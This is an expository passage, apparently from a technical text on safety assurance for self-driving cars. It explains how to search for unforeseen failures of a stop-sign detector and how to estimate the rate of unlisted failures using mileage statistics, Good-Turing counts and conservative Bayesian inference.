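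They also tried a stricter definition of failure, which counted a crash only if the car had broken a set of formal driving rules. In most of the crashes found this way, the car had behaved improperly for over a quarter of the run.

For the stop-sign detector, the program could control the fog, the position of the sun and a branch in the wind. A failure would be the vehicle entering the junction without stopping.

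### Pictures on which two networks disagree

A search for failures needs a way to recognise wrong answers, and labelling pictures by hand is expensive. Differential testing avoids labels by giving the same input to several systems built for the same task and looking for disagreements.

*DeepXplore* (2017) describes a program that creates such disagreements. It starts with a picture on which all the networks agree and selects one network at random. It then changes the picture in small steps to lower that network's confidence in the shared answer while keeping the others' confidence high. At each step, the program also tries to activate a unit that no earlier test has activated, which is meant to exercise more of what the network has learned. The program stops when the selected network gives a different answer from the rest.

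In one experiment, the researchers trained three steering networks on 101,396 frames from a public driving dataset. The program could only brighten or darken the pictures. From 2,000 starting pictures for each network, it produced 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements.

These totals are a poor guide to the number of failure modes. *DeepXplore* points out that a program can generate many disagreements with one root cause by making tiny changes to a single picture. The paper reports that activating new units made the disagreements more diverse, but it measured diversity by how far the pixel values had moved from the starting picture. When the program can only change brightness, a larger distance may just mean a larger change in brightness.

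A disagreement also doesn't show which network is wrong, which *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) lists among the method's main problems. A majority vote can help unless most of the networks make the same mistake, and if they all make it, there is no disagreement to find. Networks trained on nearly the same data are especially likely to share weaknesses. When *DeepXplore* compared two digit classifiers whose training sets differed by one picture in 60,000, it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When the sets differed by 10,000 pictures, it needed about 257 steps on average to find one. Testers of the stop-sign detector should therefore compare it with a network from another supplier, preferably one trained in another country.

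### What a pile of errors has in common

Developers often have plenty of errors from a large labelled test set but don't know what the errors have in common. Slice discovery looks for groups of pictures, or "slices", on which the network does unusually badly.

*Domino* (2022) describes an influential method. It converts each picture into a list of numbers, using a model trained on pictures and text together, so that a picture of a foggy road ends up close to the words "foggy road". It then groups pictures that have similar content and on which the network being tested makes similar errors, and looks for a phrase that lies close to each group.

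The groups can be hard to interpret. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) examined five groups that Domino had reported as weak. One clearly consisted of pictures of sportspeople, but its error rate was well below those of the groups that the paper's own method found. On another, the network did slightly better than on the data as a whole. The paper's own method searches along dimensions that people have named beforehand, which makes the results easier to interpret but excludes all other dimensions.

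*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts slice discovery to object detectors. A language model first lists hypotheses about which conditions might make the task hard, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, then describes a sample of the pictures, and the language model turns recurring features into more hypotheses. The vision-language model scores how well each object fits each hypothesis, from 0 to 1. The method keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as the score rises.

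That last check is weaker than it sounds. The program sorts the objects by score, measures the slope within a sliding window and keeps the steepest. The method allows windows of as few as five objects, and in windows that small, chance alone will often produce a steep slope. Zhang and colleagues also describe a version based on rank correlation, which seems safer.

Their method achieved a precision of 0.73 on its ten top-ranked results, against 0.63 for the best earlier method. For the evaluation, three experts studied the errors of several detectors on about 12,000 pictures and defined 21 groups where detection was weak. The researchers then replaced every detector output outside those groups with the correct answer, to exclude "open-world unknown errors". The evaluation therefore measured how well the method rediscovers groups the experts had already found, and would have given no credit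 for finding a real new one.

### Confident mistakes

A car can slow down when its detector's confidence is low, but this safeguard doesn't help when the detector wrongly reports an empty road with high confidence. Developers are also less likely to find these confident mistakes, because they often choose images to label by looking for low confidence.

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2017), Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues describe a method for finding inputs on which a model is confidently wrong. The method groups the inputs on which the model is confident by similar features. A person labels a few inputs from each group, and the method then selects more from the groups where mistakes turn up, while still occasionally sampling the others. In one experiment, all the dogs in the training pictures were black and none of the cats were, so the model could learn to tell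 the animals apart by colour and be confidently wrong about a white dog.

Grouping pictures can help testers find more failures with the same number of labels, as an invented example shows. Suppose the stop-sign detector confidently reports "no sign" in 10,000 pictures, and 100 of them do contain one. Testers who label 640 pictures at random will find about six of the missed signs. Now suppose the pictures fall into 25 groups of 400, and one group contains 80 of the missed signs. If the testers label ten pictures from each group, they will find about two missed signs in that group. They can then label its remaining 390 pictures, which brings their total to 640 labels and at least 80 missed signs.

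The ten pictures from the bad group have about a one in ten chance of showing no mistake, so the method keeps returning to groups that look harmless. The method also helps only if the missed signs are similar in the features used for grouping. If they are spread evenly over the 25 groups, the testers gain nothing.

### Paying people to beat the detector

In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Josh Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost asked online workers to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong, such as hateful pages that it labeled harmless. Workers were paid more for mistakes the classifier made with higher confidence. They found more confident mistakes than conventional sampling did, and the mistakes seemed to form coherent areas that the model had missed altogether.

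A carmaker could similarly pay the public for photographs of real stop signs that the detector misses. Participants can look beyond the developers' image collections, and will probably find cases such as a sign half covered by a Christmas decoration. But if every missed photograph earns the same bonus, participants have an incentive to photograph one difficult sign from many angles. Paying mainly for failures with new causes would be better, although someone would have to judge which causes are new.

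### Looking inside the network

Developers can also look for weaknesses by studying how the network reaches its answers. Attention maps highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced an output. If the highlighted area is the pole instead of the sign, the detector may fail when a sign hangs from a wall. In concept analysis, developers look for activity inside the network that corresponds to something people can name, such as "octagon".

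Schwalbe and Schels classed such inspection as validation in their 2020 survey, because it can expose a missing requirement. In her 2023 slides, *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, Schwalbe put attention maps, concept analysis and differential testing under verification, and left validation to traditional tests such as endurance runs. As with noisy test pictures, the right label depends on the purpose. Checking the network against a rule, such as her example that a head must belong to a person, is verification, while browsing attention maps to find out what the detector relies on is validation.

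*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) combines inspection with slice discovery. It requires a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "red" and "octagon", and then derives its answer from them. The method groups errors by the concepts the network got wrong, so testers might learn that the detector misses foggy signs because it no longer recognises red. Konforti and colleagues argue that explanations from a separate language model may be wrong because that model has no connection to the network under test. That is a fair criticism of methods like Domino and GH-ESD, but CB-SLICE needs a list of labelled concepts in advance. It also gives very small groups a low priority, which is reasonable for general debugging but less so where a rare failure can kill someone.

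Comparing two outputs of the same network takes less work. *Commit2Drive* (2026) did this with ORION, a driving model that outputs perception results and can also answer questions about the scene. Its answers about whether a hazard was present contradicted its perception output in 12.9% of the scored frames, and the answer was wrong in 84% of these disagreements. Testers can notice such contradictions without a list of failure modes, but the researchers could tell which output was wrong only because their simulator recorded the true state of the scene.

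Safety cases have so far made limited use of this kind of evidence. Mohseni and colleagues observe in their survey that designers mainly use interpretability methods to improve a network, not to support a safety assessment.

### Vision-language models as searchers and judges

Since 2025, vision-language models have taken over the work of suggesting what might go wrong, describing pictures and deciding whether an object fits a description in these searches. *HiBug2* (2025), for example, generates visual attributes suited to the task and looks for those associated with errors. Such a model can propose hundreds of hypotheses in minutes, and a wrong one does little harm if somebody checks it against labelled pictures.

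Letting the model decide what the pictures show is riskier. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six open-source models on driving scenes and found that they relied heavily on expectations from language. They made confident decisions even without a picture, responded little when the researchers changed the weather in the scene, and had persistent biases towards "yes" or "no". GH-ESD's scores come from yes-or-no questions, so they could have the same problem, although deciding whether a bicycle is lying on the ground is a different task and stronger models may do better. Testers can check whether the scores depend on the pictures by asking the same questions with the pictures removed and seeing how much the scores change.

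Testers also search for failures in the vision-language models that are becoming part of cars. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports failure rates up to five times those of random testing when the models had to write captions. The researchers identified failures by comparing a score for each caption with a threshold, which they set at 0.65 after preliminary experiments. With less strict settings, only two smaller models produced failures. The comparison with random testing is useful because both methods used the same threshold, but the number of failures means little until somebody has read the captions.

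### Can a search find what nobody foresaw?

The main objection to all these methods is that they find only unlisted instances of kinds of failure that people have partly foreseen. A search needs a space of inputs and a test for failure, and people choose both beforehand. Corso and colleagues found two new types of failure, but their definition of failure already included a car coming within half a metre of a pedestrian or of the other car. The steering experiment changed only brightness, so it could not have produced a bus with a photograph of a stop sign on its side.

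The objection is largely right about the space of inputs. If a simulator contains no decorated buses, running it for another year won't show how the car responds to them. The objection applies less to the test for failure, because that test can be very broad. For example, "the car entered the junction without stopping" specifies a harm but not its cause. The researchers foresaw that two cars might get too close, but they still needed the search to find out how the driving program would let it happen.

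A test for needless stops can catch failures even when the detector is right. For example, if the car stops because the detector correctly identifies the sign on the back of the roadworks lorry, a comparison with the labels would record a success. Testers should therefore define failure by its effect on the car where resources allow, and not only by a mismatch with a label.

Developers can also widen the range of inputs by driving on real roads, which contain things nobody thought to model. But a failure is useful only if somebody notices it. For example, a test driver who brakes at every junction out of habit may never learn that the detector missed a sign.

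Simple automatic checks can help find unlisted failures. A stop sign doesn't vanish for a tenth of a second and then return, so a gap of three frames in a series of detections reveals an error, whatever its cause. Once the car is close and the detector has found the sign, software can also calculate where the sign must have been in earlier frames and count the misses. Neither check works if the detector never detects the sign. To catch those failures, developers need a second source, such as a map, a laser scanner or a record of human drivers stopping where the detector reported nothing.

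A second, independent team widens the search further, because one with its own simulator, images and ways of thinking will look in different places. The benefit shrinks if both teams ask the same language model for ideas.

These replies only partly answer the objection. A new failure mode can still go undetected if it lies outside every simulator and dataset, is too rare for the test fleet to encounter, and leaves no trace that a check would detect. In the safety case, developers can claim that they searched a stated space with a stated test for failure, but they need a separate estimate of how often unlisted failures will occur.

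### How to judge a search

A search may find nothing because the detector is good or because the search is bad. Engineers can plant faults to tell the difference. For example, they might train a copy of the detector without pictures of snow-topped signs, confirm that it misses such signs, and give it to a search team without saying what they did. If the team finds eight of ten planted faults, the search can at least find faults like those. It will probably do worse on real faults, because engineers can plant only what they can imagine. They should also plant mild faults, because *Domino* leaves groups on which the network is only slightly weaker to future work.

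Two independent teams can test each other's searches without planting faults. Suppose team A finds 12 failure modes and team B finds 10, with six in common. Team A has found six of B's ten, so its search catches about 60% of the failure modes that another team can find. This method probably overrates both teams, because both tend to find the obvious failure modes. Statisticians can also use the overlap to estimate how many failure modes neither team found.

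Engineers can also record how many new failure modes each block of effort produces. If successive blocks of 100 hours yield nine, four, one and none, there is little point in continuing in the same way, but the detector may still have other failure modes. If the team switches to another simulator, it might find five more in the next 100 hours that the earlier search could not have found.

The team should count failure modes rather than individual failures. Two searches by Corso and colleagues each found 25 failures, but one found a single mode and the other found three. Because people can divide modes as finely as they like, the team should decide before the search what will count as a new one. One workable rule is that two failures belong to the same mode if the same fix removes both.

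### From a find to a requirement

Suppose a test car fails to stop at a stop sign, and the recording shows the shadow of a lamp post across the sign. The engineers begin by replaying the recording through the same version of the software. Replaying a failure is easier in adaptive stress testing, where the list of the search program's choices is enough to recreate the whole run. Engineers must also check a failure found in simulation against real images, because the fault may be in the simulator.

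They then find out what the failure depends on. They edit the shadow out of the picture, and the detector finds the sign. They photograph 40 other signs with and without such a shadow, and the detector misses 14 with the shadow and one without. They can now give the failure mode a name that other people can use, "misses signs crossed by a hard-edged shadow". They should also try the shadows of branches, railings and bridges, since the lamp post's shadow may be only one example of a wider weakness.

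The next step is to trace the cause. The network may have missed the sign, or a later stage may have discarded the detection. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) distinguishes such causes in navigation agents by testing perception, memory, planning and decisions separately. Its perception test takes the expected answer from another image model, so a mistake by that model could cause a failure to be attributed to the wrong part.

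If the network is responsible, engineers can ask whether it failed to detect the sign or detected it but didn't use the information. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) distinguishes the two cases by training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. If the classifier correctly detects an object when the model answers wrongly, the information was present in the model. The paper suggests improving the vision part of the model when the information is missing, and changing the training when it is present but unused. In the shadow example, the engineers might find that only two of the 1,200 stop signs in the training pictures had a similar shadow.

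Developers can then write a requirement, for example that the detector must find the sign in time on at least 95% of approaches when a hard-edged shadow covers up to half of the sign's face. Testing the detector against such shadows then becomes part of verification. After retraining, 59 new signs without a miss would be enough to support the 95% figure. ISO also expects developers to retest, on every release, any triggering event that testing has shown to cause potentially hazardous behaviour, although they may reduce the scope of retesting if they can justify it.

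Engineers cannot reproduce some failures, perhaps because the recording lacks a detail that mattered, such as the camera's temperature. They should keep these failures on the list as open items, with their recordings, so that another team can recognise them if they happen again.

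## Estimating how often unlisted failures will occur

Some failure modes probably remain after a search stops finding new ones, and developers cannot test for them individually. They can still estimate how often the remaining modes will cause failures. To do this, they run the system in conditions like those of real use, count every failure regardless of cause, and use the count to estimate future failures.

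### Why a clean run counts against unknown failures

Suppose a car has many failure modes, and mode $i$ strikes at a constant rate of $\lambda_i$ per hour, independently of the others. The chance of driving $t$ hours without any failure is

$$e^{-\lambda_1 t}\times e^{-\lambda_2 t}\times\dots = e^{-\lambda t},\qquad \lambda=\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots$$

The chance of a failure-free run of length $t$ depends only on the total failure rate $\lambda$. A long run without failures is therefore evidence that failures from foggy signs, decorated buses and causes nobody has imagined are rare in total, but it doesn't show which of these the car handles well. With 95% confidence, $\lambda$ is at most about $3/t$, the same rule as for test pictures with no failures.

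Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. The test is much shorter for more common events:

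| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

As with test pictures, even a good system can easily have a failure during the test. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. Testers can plan to allow one death if the fleet drives 435 million miles, or ten if it drives 1.56 billion. To measure the rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles and record 96 deaths, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

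Published estimates of the mileage needed to demonstrate safety vary because they use different safety targets. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares estimates of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers (RAND), 5 billion for 50% (Volvo) and 30 billion for 99.9% (Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems). It criticises all three for using the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

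Aviation engineers faced this problem decades earlier. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing cannot establish that life-critical software fails less than about once in $10^7$ to $10^9$ hours. To demonstrate a rate of one failure in $10^9$ hours, a test would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand copies running continuously about 340 years. They also rejected the usual alternative of running several independently written programs and multiplying their small failure probabilities. That calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, and checking this assumption would take just as much testing.

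Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year with a Bayesian argument, which starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. Suppose that before the test every failure rate seems equally plausible. After $t$ clean hours, the probability that the next $s$ hours will also be clean is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda (t+s)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda}=\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

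A million hours of testing without a failure therefore give only an even chance that the next million will also be failure-free. A fleet of a million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would have about a 0.3% chance of getting through its first year without a failure. Claiming better odds requires a good reason, before the test starts, to expect a low failure rate.

Past success with similar products is one such reason, but a limited one. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, uses airliners as an example. Most large airliners have turned out to have low accident rates, but when the American aviation regulator certifies a new type, it has to decide whether that type will be an exception.

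### Where a validation target comes from

Deaths are too rare to count before release, so developers look for a more frequent event that can lead to them. For automatic emergency braking, an annex to ISO's 2019 specification uses braking that lasts longer than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would see no need for it.

The developers first simulate two cars travelling at the same speed, one behind the other. The front car brakes for no reason. The simulation draws the gap between the cars and the reaction time of the driver behind from known distributions, and repeats this many times to find the share $P$ of false braking events that end in a collision. Traffic statistics then give the number of cars $N$, the average distance $K$ that each drives in a year, and the number $A_v$ of rear-end collisions a year on roads with speed limit $v$. The target distance between false braking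 events is

$$D = P \times C_a \times \frac{N K}{A_v},$$

where $C_a$ is a safety factor. With invented figures, 30 million cars that each drive 12,000 km a year and have 60,000 such collisions cover 6 million km per collision. If one false braking event in ten causes a collision, the car may brake falsely once in 600,000 km. A safety factor of 2 raises that to 1.2 million km.

ISO aims for drivers to face no greater risk of a rear-end collision than they would in a car without the system. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports that French law requires a version of this principle for railways, where a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. But the formula doesn't guarantee that ISO's aim is met. With a safety factor of 1, false braking could add as many rear-end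 collisions as happen today, doubling the total unless the system also prevented some. On the other hand, $NK$ counts driving on all roads while $A_v$ counts collisions on only some of them, which makes the target stricter than it needs to be.

Driving 1.2 million km once without false braking is not enough to show that the target is met. If false braking occurs exactly once in $D$ km on average, a car has a 37% chance of getting through $D$ km without it, so a clean run gives only 63% confidence. Another annex has the general formula. To show a rate of at most $\lambda$ with confidence $\alpha$, the clean distance must be

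$$\tau = -\frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\lambda}.$$

(ISO's text has "greater than or equal to λ", which must be a slip.) For 95% confidence, the required distance is 3.6 million km, which a hundred cars could drive in three months at 400 km a day each. This distance is feasible, unlike 275 million miles, because false braking is much more common than death.

The mix of driving conditions also matters. ISO's example specifies 50% day, 35% night and 15% dusk, with 60% of the data at speeds up to 40 km/h and the rest at up to 80 km/h. It divides the weather into six kinds, including 5% fog and 5% snow, though the six shares add up to only 97%.

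Testers have to decide in advance what happens after a failure. If they leave the system as it is and keep the failure in the count, they need $4.74/\lambda$ in total instead of $3/\lambda$, or 5.7 million km in the example. If the failure occurs in the first few kilometres, this requires more additional driving than starting again from zero, as ISO notes. But testers prove nothing by restarting the count for an unchanged system, because any system will eventually produce a long enough clean run if they keep restarting. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would take about 23 million km on average to do so. If the developers have fixed the cause, the system is a new version, and restarting the count is reasonable.

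### Counting the failures that happened once

Most real tests produce failures, and how often each kind recurs helps to estimate how many kinds haven't been seen yet. If every kind in the log has occurred many times, the test has probably found most of them, but if most have occurred only once, many more probably remain.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good turned this idea into a formula during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. It takes only a few lines to derive for driving. In a test of $T$ hours, mode $i$ fails to appear with probability $e^{-\lambda_i T}$ and appears exactly once with probability $\lambda_i T e^{-\lambda_i T}$. The expected total rate of the modes that never appeared is therefore

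$$\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i T}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \lambda_i T e^{-\lambda_i T}=\frac{\text{expected number of modes seen exactly once}}{T}.$$

Nobody knows the $\lambda_i$, but testers can count the modes they saw once. Suppose a car drives for 10,000 hours and has 30 failures, which belong to 14 modes. Eight of the modes occurred once, three occurred twice and three occurred more often. The unseen modes have an estimated total rate of

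$$\frac{8}{10{,}000}=0.0008\text{ per hour},$$

or one failure in 1,250 hours. The car as a whole fails at about 0.003 per hour, so roughly a quarter of its future failures will come from modes that are not in the log. If the developers could remove all 14 modes perfectly, this quarter would remain.

The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}/T$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of modes seen once and twice. Here that is 0.0004 per hour, so the true rate could be close to zero or as high as about 0.0015. The method is also a poor guide when testing finds no failures. After 10,000 hours without a failure, it gives an estimate of exactly zero, whereas the $3/t$ rule gives an upper bound of 0.0003 per hour.

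The estimate depends on how testers group the failures. If two of the eight were missed signs, one crossed by the shadow of a lamp post and the other by the shadow of a railing, a tester might count them as one mode seen twice. The estimate would then fall to 0.0006, although the car is the same. This is another reason to decide in advance what counts as one mode.

If developers fix each failure mode as soon as it appears during the test, every mode appears only once, and the formula gives the average rate of discovery over the whole test instead of the current rate. They can avoid this by also running the old version on recordings from later drives and counting how often the old failures recur.

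### Ten common failures or a thousand rare ones

Many companies improve their self-driving cars by driving them until something fails, fixing it and driving on. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, argued that this process may never make the cars safe enough if the real world contains a "heavy tail" of rare surprises.

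A calculation shows why. Car A has ten failure modes, each with a rate of 0.0001 per hour. Car B has a thousand, each with a rate of 0.000001. Both cars fail at 0.001 per hour in total, or once in 1,000 hours. Developers fix every mode perfectly the first time it appears. After $T$ hours, a mode with rate $\lambda_i$ has survived undiscovered with probability $e^{-\lambda_i T}$, so the expected remaining failure rates are:

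| Hours driven | Car A: ten modes | Car B: a thousand modes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.00037 | 0.00099 |
| 100,000 | 0.00000005 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000,000 | effectively 0 | 0.00037 |

After 100,000 hours, the developers of car A have almost certainly fixed all ten failure modes. The developers of car B have fixed about 95, but their car is only about 10% safer than when they began. Its remaining failure rate is about 20,000 times that of car A.

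At the start, a manager who looks only at the failure rate can't tell the two cars apart. Counting repeated failures reveals the difference much sooner. Suppose both teams drive 10,000 hours without fixing anything. Each can expect about ten failures. In car A, fewer than four of these will come from modes that have appeared exactly once, and the rest from modes that have appeared at least twice. In car B, almost all ten will come from modes that have appeared exactly once. Good and Turing's formula then correctly gives a rate for unseen modes of about 0.0004 per hour in car A and 0.001 in car B.

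Car B does better if its failure modes are related, because one fix can then remove several. Retraining a detector on signs with lamp-post shadows may also help it detect signs with shadows from railings and bridges, which no test car has encountered. If every fix removed two undiscovered modes as well as its target, car B's rate after 100,000 hours would be 0.00074 instead of 0.0009. That is still far above car A's rate, so a team in this position needs fixes that cover whole groups of related failures.

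*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* says that vehicles must be able to detect that they are facing a surprise and remain safe despite it. More recently, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman called remote assistance the "unlikely hero" and urged companies to take seriously how well it works. A person in a control room can handle a scene that no engineer foresaw, but usually only if the car detects that it needs help. The car won't request help if its detector wrongly reports, with high confidence, that a junction is empty.

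### Starting from what the developers already know

The mileage formulas do not distinguish between a carefully verified car and an untested prototype. Bayesian methods can account for earlier work, but they normally require a complete prior distribution, which specifies how plausible each possible failure rate was before the test. Nobody has grounds for that much detail, and Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that choosing a standard prior for convenience can make the result dangerously optimistic.

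They recommend conservative Bayesian inference instead. Assessors state only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below some value. They then report the worst result that any prior distribution fitting this statement would give.

Suppose the stop-sign system must miss no more than one approach in 10,000. From their work before the road test, the assessors are 90% confident that it misses at most one in 100,000. They have no opinion about the other 10%. In general, write $\theta$ for the prior confidence, $\varepsilon$ for the lower miss rate and $r$ for the required one. The worst prior makes the clean run as uninformative as it can:

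- It puts the whole 90% at exactly one in 100,000, the highest miss rate that the statement allows.
- It puts the other 10% just above one in 10,000, so the system breaks the requirement by the smallest possible margin and is hard to catch.

After $n$ approaches without a miss, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system meets the requirement as at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-r)^n}.$$

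This reaches 95% after about 8,300 clean approaches. The ordinary rule, which ignores earlier work, requires almost 30,000. The saving depends heavily on the prior confidence:

| Prior confidence in at most one miss per 100,000 | Clean approaches needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

With 50% confidence, the conservative method needs more testing than the ordinary rule because it is used to find the probability that this particular system meets the requirement, which is a harder problem.

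A single miss reduces confidence in the requirement to zero. The assessors said only that the miss rate was probably below one in 100,000, which includes a rate of zero. The worst prior therefore now puts the whole 90% at zero, which the miss rules out, and all the remaining belief lies above the limit. To recover confidence, the assessors have to add something they believed from the start, for example that no camera system misses fewer than one sign in a million. With that floor, they would need about 54,000 approaches in total, including the one with the miss.

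The hard part is justifying the 90%. Zhao and colleagues sketch how a robustness proof might justify it. If all possible inputs are points on a line, the proofs cover a stretch around each test input. If every input is also equally likely, the error rate is at most the share of the line that the proofs leave uncovered. The assessors then choose their confidence in that bound, allowing for bugs in the prover and for the possibility that the correct answer changes within a proven stretch. This doesn't work for camera pictures, because the proofs cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs and the bound is close to 100%. Zhao and colleagues accept that relying on expert judgement and experience with similar networks seems unavoidable.

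Another problem with using verification results here is that the prior concerns all failures, while verification covers only those on the list. A detector may pass every test in fog, darkness and rain and still miss signs crossed by a shadow. The 90% figure depends partly on a belief that unlisted failures are rare. The results of a good search or the record of an earlier version can support that belief, but tests of known weaknesses alone hardly can.

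For conventional software, assessors sometimes use a stronger prior, which assigns some probability to the program having no faults. If they set this at 70%, the chance of failure-free operation never falls below 70%, however long the fleet drives. This avoids the pessimistic result of Littlewood and Strigini. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that such a prior can apply to learned models, because failures in these models are so easy to find that nobody could believe a model is free of faults.

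### Weighting local failures by how often they matter

Another approach builds the failure rate up from many small pieces. Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into $m$ small cells, estimate how often the classifier is wrong in each, and weight the results by the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the component meets in use:

$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^m \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i.$$

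Here $\lambda$ is the chance of misclassifying the next input, $\text{Op}_i$ is the chance that this input falls into cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the error rate within the cell. The method has four steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between two known inputs with different correct labels, and make the cells smaller than that. All inputs in a cell should then have the same correct label.
2. Estimate the operational profile by placing a smooth bump of probability on every recorded input and adding up the bumps.
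3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. If a cell contains recorded inputs with different labels, assume that the classifier is always wrong there.
4. Combine the cells and calculate how uncertain the total is.

Dong and colleagues demonstrated this on three artificial datasets, in which each input is a point in a square. The first comes from a challenge posed by Siemens Mobility, the railway company. Dividing the square into cells 0.004 wide gives 62,500 cells.

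| Dataset | Error on test data | Average over cells, unweighted | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens data, the profile raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49% because the classifier makes most of its errors near the border between the classes, where inputs are also common.

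The gap between the estimates and the test errors is more worrying. Dong and colleagues assume that their data represent real use, in which case the ordinary test error measures the same thing as the weighted estimate and the two should roughly agree. Instead, the estimate is about a quarter of the test error for the Siemens data and a tenth for the sparse data. One likely reason is how the method treats cells that contain no recorded input. The correct label there is unknown, so the method uses the classifier's own most frequent answer as the label. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no error there. Sparse data leave more empty cells, which would explain why the gap is widest for the sparse data.

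The published uncertainty is also doubtful. For the Siemens data, the paper gives a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.4899% with 97.5% confidence. With that variance, the paper's formula gives a bound of about 0.88%. The published bound matches the formula only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

The space of possible pictures has too many dimensions to divide into cells. Dong and colleagues therefore used a network that compresses each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the profile in that smaller space, and examined the surroundings of a random sample of pictures. For the small pictures in CIFAR-10, this took 6.7 seconds per picture, or about 19 hours for 10,000.

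They compared ordinary networks with networks trained on deliberately altered images. On CIFAR-10, training on altered images raised the test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated failure rate. Which network is better depends on how real inputs differ from the recorded ones. The method assumes that real inputs are spread evenly around the recorded ones, like random noise, but images from a camera are more likely to differ because of a new angle or a shadow.

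For unlisted failures, the main limitation of the picture version is that it samples only near pictures the developers already have. If none of those pictures shows a bus with a stop sign printed on its side, no sampled region contains one, and the estimate doesn't account for such buses. Weighting by the profile is a good way to combine local test results, but it can't replace driving in places where new things may turn up.

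### When the assumptions fail

All these estimates treat test driving as a fair sample of real driving. Suppose fog makes up 1% of the test hours but 5% of the hours in service. Even if the test had no failures, the car might still fail in fog and only in fog, so the upper bound on the failure rate in service has to be five times as high. In general, testers can compare each condition's share of service hours with its share of test hours and multiply the bound by the largest ratio. If the test contains no snow, the ratio is infinite, and the test gives no bound for a car that will drive in snow.

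The human benchmark raises a similar problem. Koopman (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the accident rate of human drivers varies with many factors and companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09 deaths includes motorcyclists, who die at about twenty times the overall rate per mile. Excluding them would lower the benchmark and raise the required mileage.

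The hours must also be independent. A hundred cars driving in one city for a month collect 72,000 hours of data, all from the same month of weather. If low winter sun blinds the cameras, it will affect all the cars in the same weeks, and a test in July will miss the problem. Zhao and colleagues report a belief among researchers that dependence between successive trials matters little when failures are absent or rare, but they call for more study. Spreading the same number of hours over several cities and seasons is sensible either way.

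Software updates are harder to deal with. Strigini (2025), in the same mailing-list discussion as Koopman, described the RAND calculation as a straightforward inference for a system that doesn't change and that people keep using in the same way. Koopman noted that every update, perhaps one a week, may invalidate earlier experience. Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars drive 420,000 miles in a week. If each weekly version were judged only on its own miles, a week without deaths would show only that its death rate was below about 650 times the human rate.

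A small change to the training data can alter a network's output for any input, so developers can't assume that a new version is at least as good as the last. Still, discarding all the miles driven by earlier versions seems too strict when an update changes little. ISO expects the distance between unwanted behaviours to rise as developers remove faults and to fall again when they add functions. Zhao and colleagues mention an extension of conservative Bayesian inference that allows the failure rate to change between versions. It requires assessors to state how strongly they believe the new version is better, and on what evidence.

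Testers must also notice the failures. If they notice only a share $d$ of them, $t$ hours with no observed failures support a bound of $3/(dt)$ instead of $3/t$, so the bound doubles if they miss half. Planted faults can help to estimate $d$, but $d$ may be zero for an unlisted failure mode, as when a car passes a hidden stop sign at an empty junction and nobody realises it was there. Deaths and serious crashes rarely go unnoticed, which is one advantage of counting them. Missed signs are frequent enough to measure before release, but measuring them requires a second source that shows where the signs are.

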